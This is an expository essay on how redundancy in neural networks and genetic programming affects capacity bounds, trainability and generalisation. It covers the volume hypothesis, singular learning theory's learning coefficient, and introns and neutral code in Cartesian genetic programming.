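Guohao Shen argues in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* that reordering neurons has two benefits. The first is a smaller upper bound on an architecture's capacity, measured by its covering number. This is the smallest number of functions such that every function the architecture can compute lies within a distance ε of one of them. Because reordered networks compute the same function, Shen could divide an upper bound on the covering number by the number of possible orders.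 For one hidden layer of 128 neurons, that number is 128!, or about 10²¹⁵.

The practical gain is much smaller, because bounds on the error on new data depend on the logarithm of the covering number. For a ReLU network with an input vector of ten numbers with length at most 1, 128 hidden neurons, parameters between −1 and 1, and ε = 0.1, the logarithm of Shen's bound is about 18,100 before the division. The division reduces it by 496, less than 3%. Shen acknowledges that the bound still grows with the number of parameters and may not be useful for very large networks.

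Redundancy can also make training easier. Suppose that gradient descent always succeeds if it starts close enough to a particular solution. Every solution made by reordering its neurons has a region of good starting points too. Four different neurons can be ordered in 24 ways, so if the regions don't overlap, a random start is 24 times as likely to fall in one of them as in the original region alone.

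This doesn't show that wider networks are easier to train, because each region also takes up a smaller share of a larger parameter space. Suppose each neuron has three parameters, each with a 10% chance of starting close enough to its target. With five neurons, the chance of success is 5! × 10⁻¹⁵, or about 10⁻¹³. With ten, it is 10! × 10⁻³⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. So the argument for width has to rely on the additional solutions that padding creates, which Şimşek and colleagues count and Shen does not.

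### Large networks that predict well

By a traditional rule, a network should have fewer parameters than training examples. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, found exceptions. They generated data with a random network of ten hidden tanh neurons, then trained networks with 10 to 50 hidden neurons on 2,000 examples. A network with ten hidden neurons could achieve zero error, but the trained networks with 40 had the lowest average error on both the training data and new data. With only 200 examples, networks with 30 hidden neurons gave the best predictions, although even the smallest network had more than 200 parameters.

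They also trained networks to recognise ten people from 50 photographs. The largest network had 18,210 parameters, or about 364 per photograph, and made the fewest mistakes on new photographs. Training all the networks for twice as long made little difference.

Lawrence and colleagues thought that larger networks did better because they were easier to train. No network in the first experiment reached zero error, and the larger networks' advantage shrank when the comparison used the best run of each size instead of the average. The researchers expected extra neurons to do harm if the small networks could be trained perfectly.

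More recent experiments suggest that ease of training is not the whole explanation. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compared gradient descent with random guessing, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. Random guessing removes any advantage in training. Every weight was either −1 or 1, and the standard network had 75,958 weights while the wider one had 151,862.

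Real guessing would take far too long, so they estimated its result with a random walk through the possible weights. The walk keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and favours combinations with low estimates. This lets it reach networks that fit the training data perfectly, which ordinary sampling would almost never find. The table shows the accuracy on new images of handwritten digits, where guessing the digit at random would get 10% right.

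| Training images | Standard, random guessing | Wider, random guessing | Standard, gradient descent | Wider, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 30.9% | 58.7% | 59.5% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 68.7% | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 77.1% | 88.5% | 89.0% |

The wider network was better in every row with both methods. On images of clothing, it was better in five of six comparisons and worse by 0.1 percentage points in the other. The differences are mostly small, but a rule based on counting parameters would predict that the narrower network does better. The number of parameters limits which functions a network can compute, but it is little help in predicting which of them training will find.

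### Why simple functions take up more room

One possible reason large networks predict well is that simple functions occupy more of the parameter space. For example, the function f(x) = abx has two parameters, a and b, each between 0 and 1. Their possible settings form a square with area 1. The function depends only on the product ab, so one parameter would be enough.

The settings with ab below 0.001 lie along two edges of the square, because the product is small if either parameter is small. Their area is

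0.001 · (1 + ln 1000) ≈ 0.0079.

The settings with ab between 0.499 and 0.501 form a thin curved strip with area

0.002 · ln 2 ≈ 0.0014.

A random setting is therefore 5.7 times as likely to compute nearly the zero function as to have a slope near 0.5, even though the range around 0.5 is twice as wide. The next table shows that redundancy causes this difference.

| Function | Slope within 0.001 of 0 | Slope within 0.001 of 0.5 | Ratio |
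|---|---|---|---|
| px | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 0.5 |
| abx | 0.0079 | 0.0014 | 5.7 |
| abcx | 0.0318 | 0.0005 | 66 |

The areas can also be expressed in bits, since picking out a region that fills a fraction V of the parameter space takes log₂(1/V) bits. This is 7.0 bits for the near-zero functions with two parameters and 9.5 bits for slopes near 0.5. A larger region therefore has a shorter description, even though the cost function contains no complexity term.

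A large volume can also lead to good predictions. Suppose that the correct function fills one millionth of the parameter space. Random guessing then takes about a million tries on average to find it. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has a chance of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, of fitting 200 random examples. The chance of accepting such a function before finding the correct one is therefore below 0.1%, regardless of the number of parameters.

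According to Pakman and colleagues, earlier studies found that the probability that random weights produce a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially as the function's description gets longer. They regard this bias towards simplicity as the real explanation, and the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of it. How well a solution predicts depends on the true function, so a large volume can't help if that function is complicated.

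### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory turns this idea into a formula for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives every parameter setting a weight that depends on how well the setting explains the data, rather than choosing one setting.

Let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose error is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^κ · (ln(1/ε))^(k − 1),

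where c is a constant, κ is the learning coefficient and k is called the multiplicity. The usual symbol for the learning coefficient is λ, which already stands for the weight of the complexity term. A smaller κ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so good settings are less rare. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters and no redundancy, κ is d/2.

The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of its total weight, so a Bayesian learner prefers regions with low free energy. For m training examples it is approximately

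F ≈ m·E + κ · ln m − (k − 1) · ln ln m,

where E is the region's lowest average error, measured as a negative log-probability. Among solutions with the same error, the one with the smallest learning coefficient therefore wins once there are enough data, as *Patterning* (2026) explains. The second term acts like a complexity term that nobody had to add.

In the two-parameter example, κ is ½ for both the zero function and the function with slope 0.5. They differ only in k, which is 2 for the zero function and 1 for the other. The zero function's advantage therefore grows very slowly with the amount of data.

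The coefficient itself changes when a neuron has more inputs. Take a neuron without an activation function that computes a·(b₁x₁ + … + b₁₀x₁₀). If a is zero, all ten incoming weights can take any value, and κ is ½. For any other function, all ten slopes must have the right values, so κ is 5. This difference adds 4.5·ln m to the free energy of a nonzero function. With 100 examples, the nonzero function has the lower free energy only if it reduces the average error by more than about 0.21. With 10,000 examples, a reduction of about 0.004 is enough.

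An idle neuron of this kind adds eleven parameters to a network but raises κ by at most ½, which is why a huge network can still count as simple under the theory.

### Measurements on trained networks

Exact learning coefficients are known for few architectures. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists results for deep networks without activation functions, but derives only upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. For other trained networks, researchers estimate a local coefficient by sampling parameters around the trained weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) defines this local coefficient through the volume within a small ball around a local minimum, which avoids having to find the best possible network first.

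*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that the estimates can distinguish networks trained under different settings even if their training errors are similar. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) cites a test on modular addition, in which sums start again from zero on reaching a number p. In networks that had learned the rule, the coefficient rose in proportion to p.

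For networks that multiply by a 100 × 100 matrix of rank r (the number of independent rows), the same work predicts a coefficient of r·(200 − r)/2, which is 950 for rank 10 and 5,000 for full rank. Another of its experiments restricted the inputs, and the estimates were lower than the theoretical values. This may mean that the networks are simpler on the inputs that occur, but the estimates could also be too low.

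A measure of complexity can be good without explaining why training finds simple solutions. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) objects that the theory behind the coefficient has been proved only for Bayesian learning, while gradient descent follows a single path. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) answers this objection by citing a growing list of experiments in which the theory gave useful information about networks trained by gradient descent. These experiments support using the coefficient to describe trained networks, but they are weaker evidence that gradient descent chooses between solutions as a Bayesian learner would.

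### Does gradient descent prefer large regions?

According to the volume hypothesis, a region's volume is the main factor, apart from the error, in whether gradient descent ends there. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strongest form of the hypothesis unrealistic and proposes weaker ones.

If volume were all that mattered, as the strong form of the hypothesis holds, random guessing would do as well as gradient descent. In Pakman and colleagues' table, the standard network did 30 percentage points worse with random guessing than with gradient descent when there were 30 images, and 13.5 points worse when there were 600. The gap generally shrank with more data, which may explain why the hypothesis was rejected in a study with at most 32 examples but supported in one with much more data. In a few comparisons, though, the gap grew slightly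 between 300 and 600 images, and the experiments don't show whether it eventually disappears.

Redundancy also doesn't always favour simple functions. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied networks that must reconstruct a low-rank matrix from a few measurements, in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* They proved that with tanh, or with no activation function, random guessing gets worse as the network gets wider. In the limit, the guessed networks do no better than ones drawn without looking at the data. With no activation function and suitably scaled weights, random guessing improves as the network gets deeper and eventually becomes perfect. In their experiments, gradient descent did well on both wide and deep networks.

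The example with abx helps explain why depth and width have different effects. Greater depth multiplies more random numbers together, and the products pile up near zero. Greater width adds more products, and the sum of many independent positive and negative products approaches an ordinary bell curve. In a very wide network, the entries of the matrix behave like independent random numbers, so fitting some of them reveals nothing about the others. The effect of extra parameters therefore depends on how they combine as well as how many there are.

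A network in a larger region doesn't always predict better either. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different amounts of data and measured the region around each one by moving away from the trained weights in 500 random directions until the training error crossed a threshold. When they measured the error on a small training set of digits or photographs, the network trained on that set had the largest region. Networks trained on more data also fitted the small set and predicted new images much better, but their regions were smaller.

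This is consistent with the idea that gradient descent finds large regions, but not with the idea that the largest region holds the best solution. More data shrank almost all the regions, and those of the worse solutions shrank faster. In modular arithmetic and in a task with points arranged in a spiral, however, training sometimes found a network with a smaller region than the alternatives.

Such measurements are rough. Fan and colleagues point out that many regions have infinite true volume because ReLU weights can be rescaled. Their method also reaches only points on a straight line from the trained weights, and one unusually long direction can dominate the result. These errors probably don't change the ranking in most cases, because the differences between their networks were so large.

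### Does useless code help evolution?

In genetic programming, useless code, known as introns, may protect useful code from crossover and may store material that later becomes useful. John Koza found that removing introns in every generation made the search perform worse, which seems to support at least one of these arguments for keeping them.

Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, tested whether a search can do without introns. Their method doesn't pass programs from one generation to the next. It stores a weight for each rule of a grammar, such as "an expression can be a variable" or "an expression can be the sum of two expressions". Each generation works as follows:

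1. The system builds 500 new programs from the grammar and chooses rules with probabilities proportional to their weights.
2. It slightly raises the weights of the rules that appear in the two best programs.
3. It slightly lowers the weights of the rules that appear in the two worst.
4. It occasionally changes a weight at random.

The method has no crossover, so introns cannot serve to protect code from it. If introns were useful in themselves, the method should either produce them anyway or perform badly without them. It did neither when the task was to find the law for how far a spring and a damper, side by side, move under a constant force. Its average program size stayed almost constant, while standard genetic programming bloated. After two million evaluations per run, a version of the method with separate weights for each level of the tree had found the exact law in 5 of 20 runs, and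 standard genetic programming had found it in none.

The result shows that a search driven by fitness doesn't have to bloat, but it is weak evidence that the new method is better. If the two methods were equally good, all five successes would still come from the new one about 2% of the time. A simpler version with one set of weights for the whole tree never found the law. The grammar also ruled out formulas that mix physical units, such as adding seconds to metres, which shrank the search space. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of removing crossover.

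Cartesian genetic programming, developed by Julian Miller and Peter Thomson, offers a better test of stored material. A program is a fixed-length, numbered list of nodes. Each node has an operation and the numbers of the earlier nodes it takes as inputs. One more number identifies the output node. Nodes that the output doesn't depend on are inactive, like switched-off neurons. Usually a single parent produces four mutated children, and a child replaces it if it is at least as fit.

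Suppose the target is again x² + x + 1, and the output is node 1, which computes x + 1 with an error of 7.7. Mutations can turn node 2 into x·x and node 3 into the sum of nodes 1 and 2 without affecting the output. If a later mutation makes node 3 the output, the error falls to 0. A system that accepted only improvements would have rejected the first two changes.

In 2000, Vesselin Vassilev and Miller found that such neutral changes were important for evolving circuits that multiply binary numbers. Miller and Stephen Smith reported in 2006 that the search worked best with very long lists in which more than 95% of the nodes were inactive. Andrew Turner and Miller later showed that inactive nodes provide a benefit beyond that of redundant code in the active part of a program.

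But neutrality doesn't help on every problem. Tina Yu and Miller had presented a simplified parity task as a success for neutral search. In 2005, Mark Collins found that randomly sampling programs without inactive nodes solved it considerably faster. The inactive nodes had biased the neutral search towards programs that were less likely to be solutions. A good result with neutral code should therefore be compared with random search, as well as with the same system without neutrality.

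Cartesian genetic programming gets the benefits of neutrality without bloat because the length of the list is fixed. Its success supports accepting changes that leave fitness the same and keeping some spare material, but not letting programs grow without limit.

### When to penalise redundancy

The safest time to remove exact redundancy from a neural network is usually after training. Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 networks with ten hidden neurons to imitate one with four, and all of them reached essentially zero error. Every one of the 500 hidden neurons was either a copy of one of the four original neurons or part of a group that contributed nothing. The extra width helped during training, but merging the copies and deleting those groups afterward would leave four neurons in each network.

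Penalizing complexity during training makes sense when the goal is to choose between different functions, as in the experiments with formal languages, or when the network must learn to work with few connections. The penalty can start weak and become stronger, as in the sparse language models of Gao and colleagues, so that the spare neurons are available early in training.

Evolving programs usually requires some control on bloat during the search. If useful changes require several neutral steps, a size limit with room for spare code is often better than lexicographic pressure. But lexicographic pressure can also make a problem solvable, as with the variants of MAJORITY.

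Exact redundancy can stay if storage and running time don't matter. It may even be useful if training will continue on new data, since an idle neuron or inactive node can still take on a new role.
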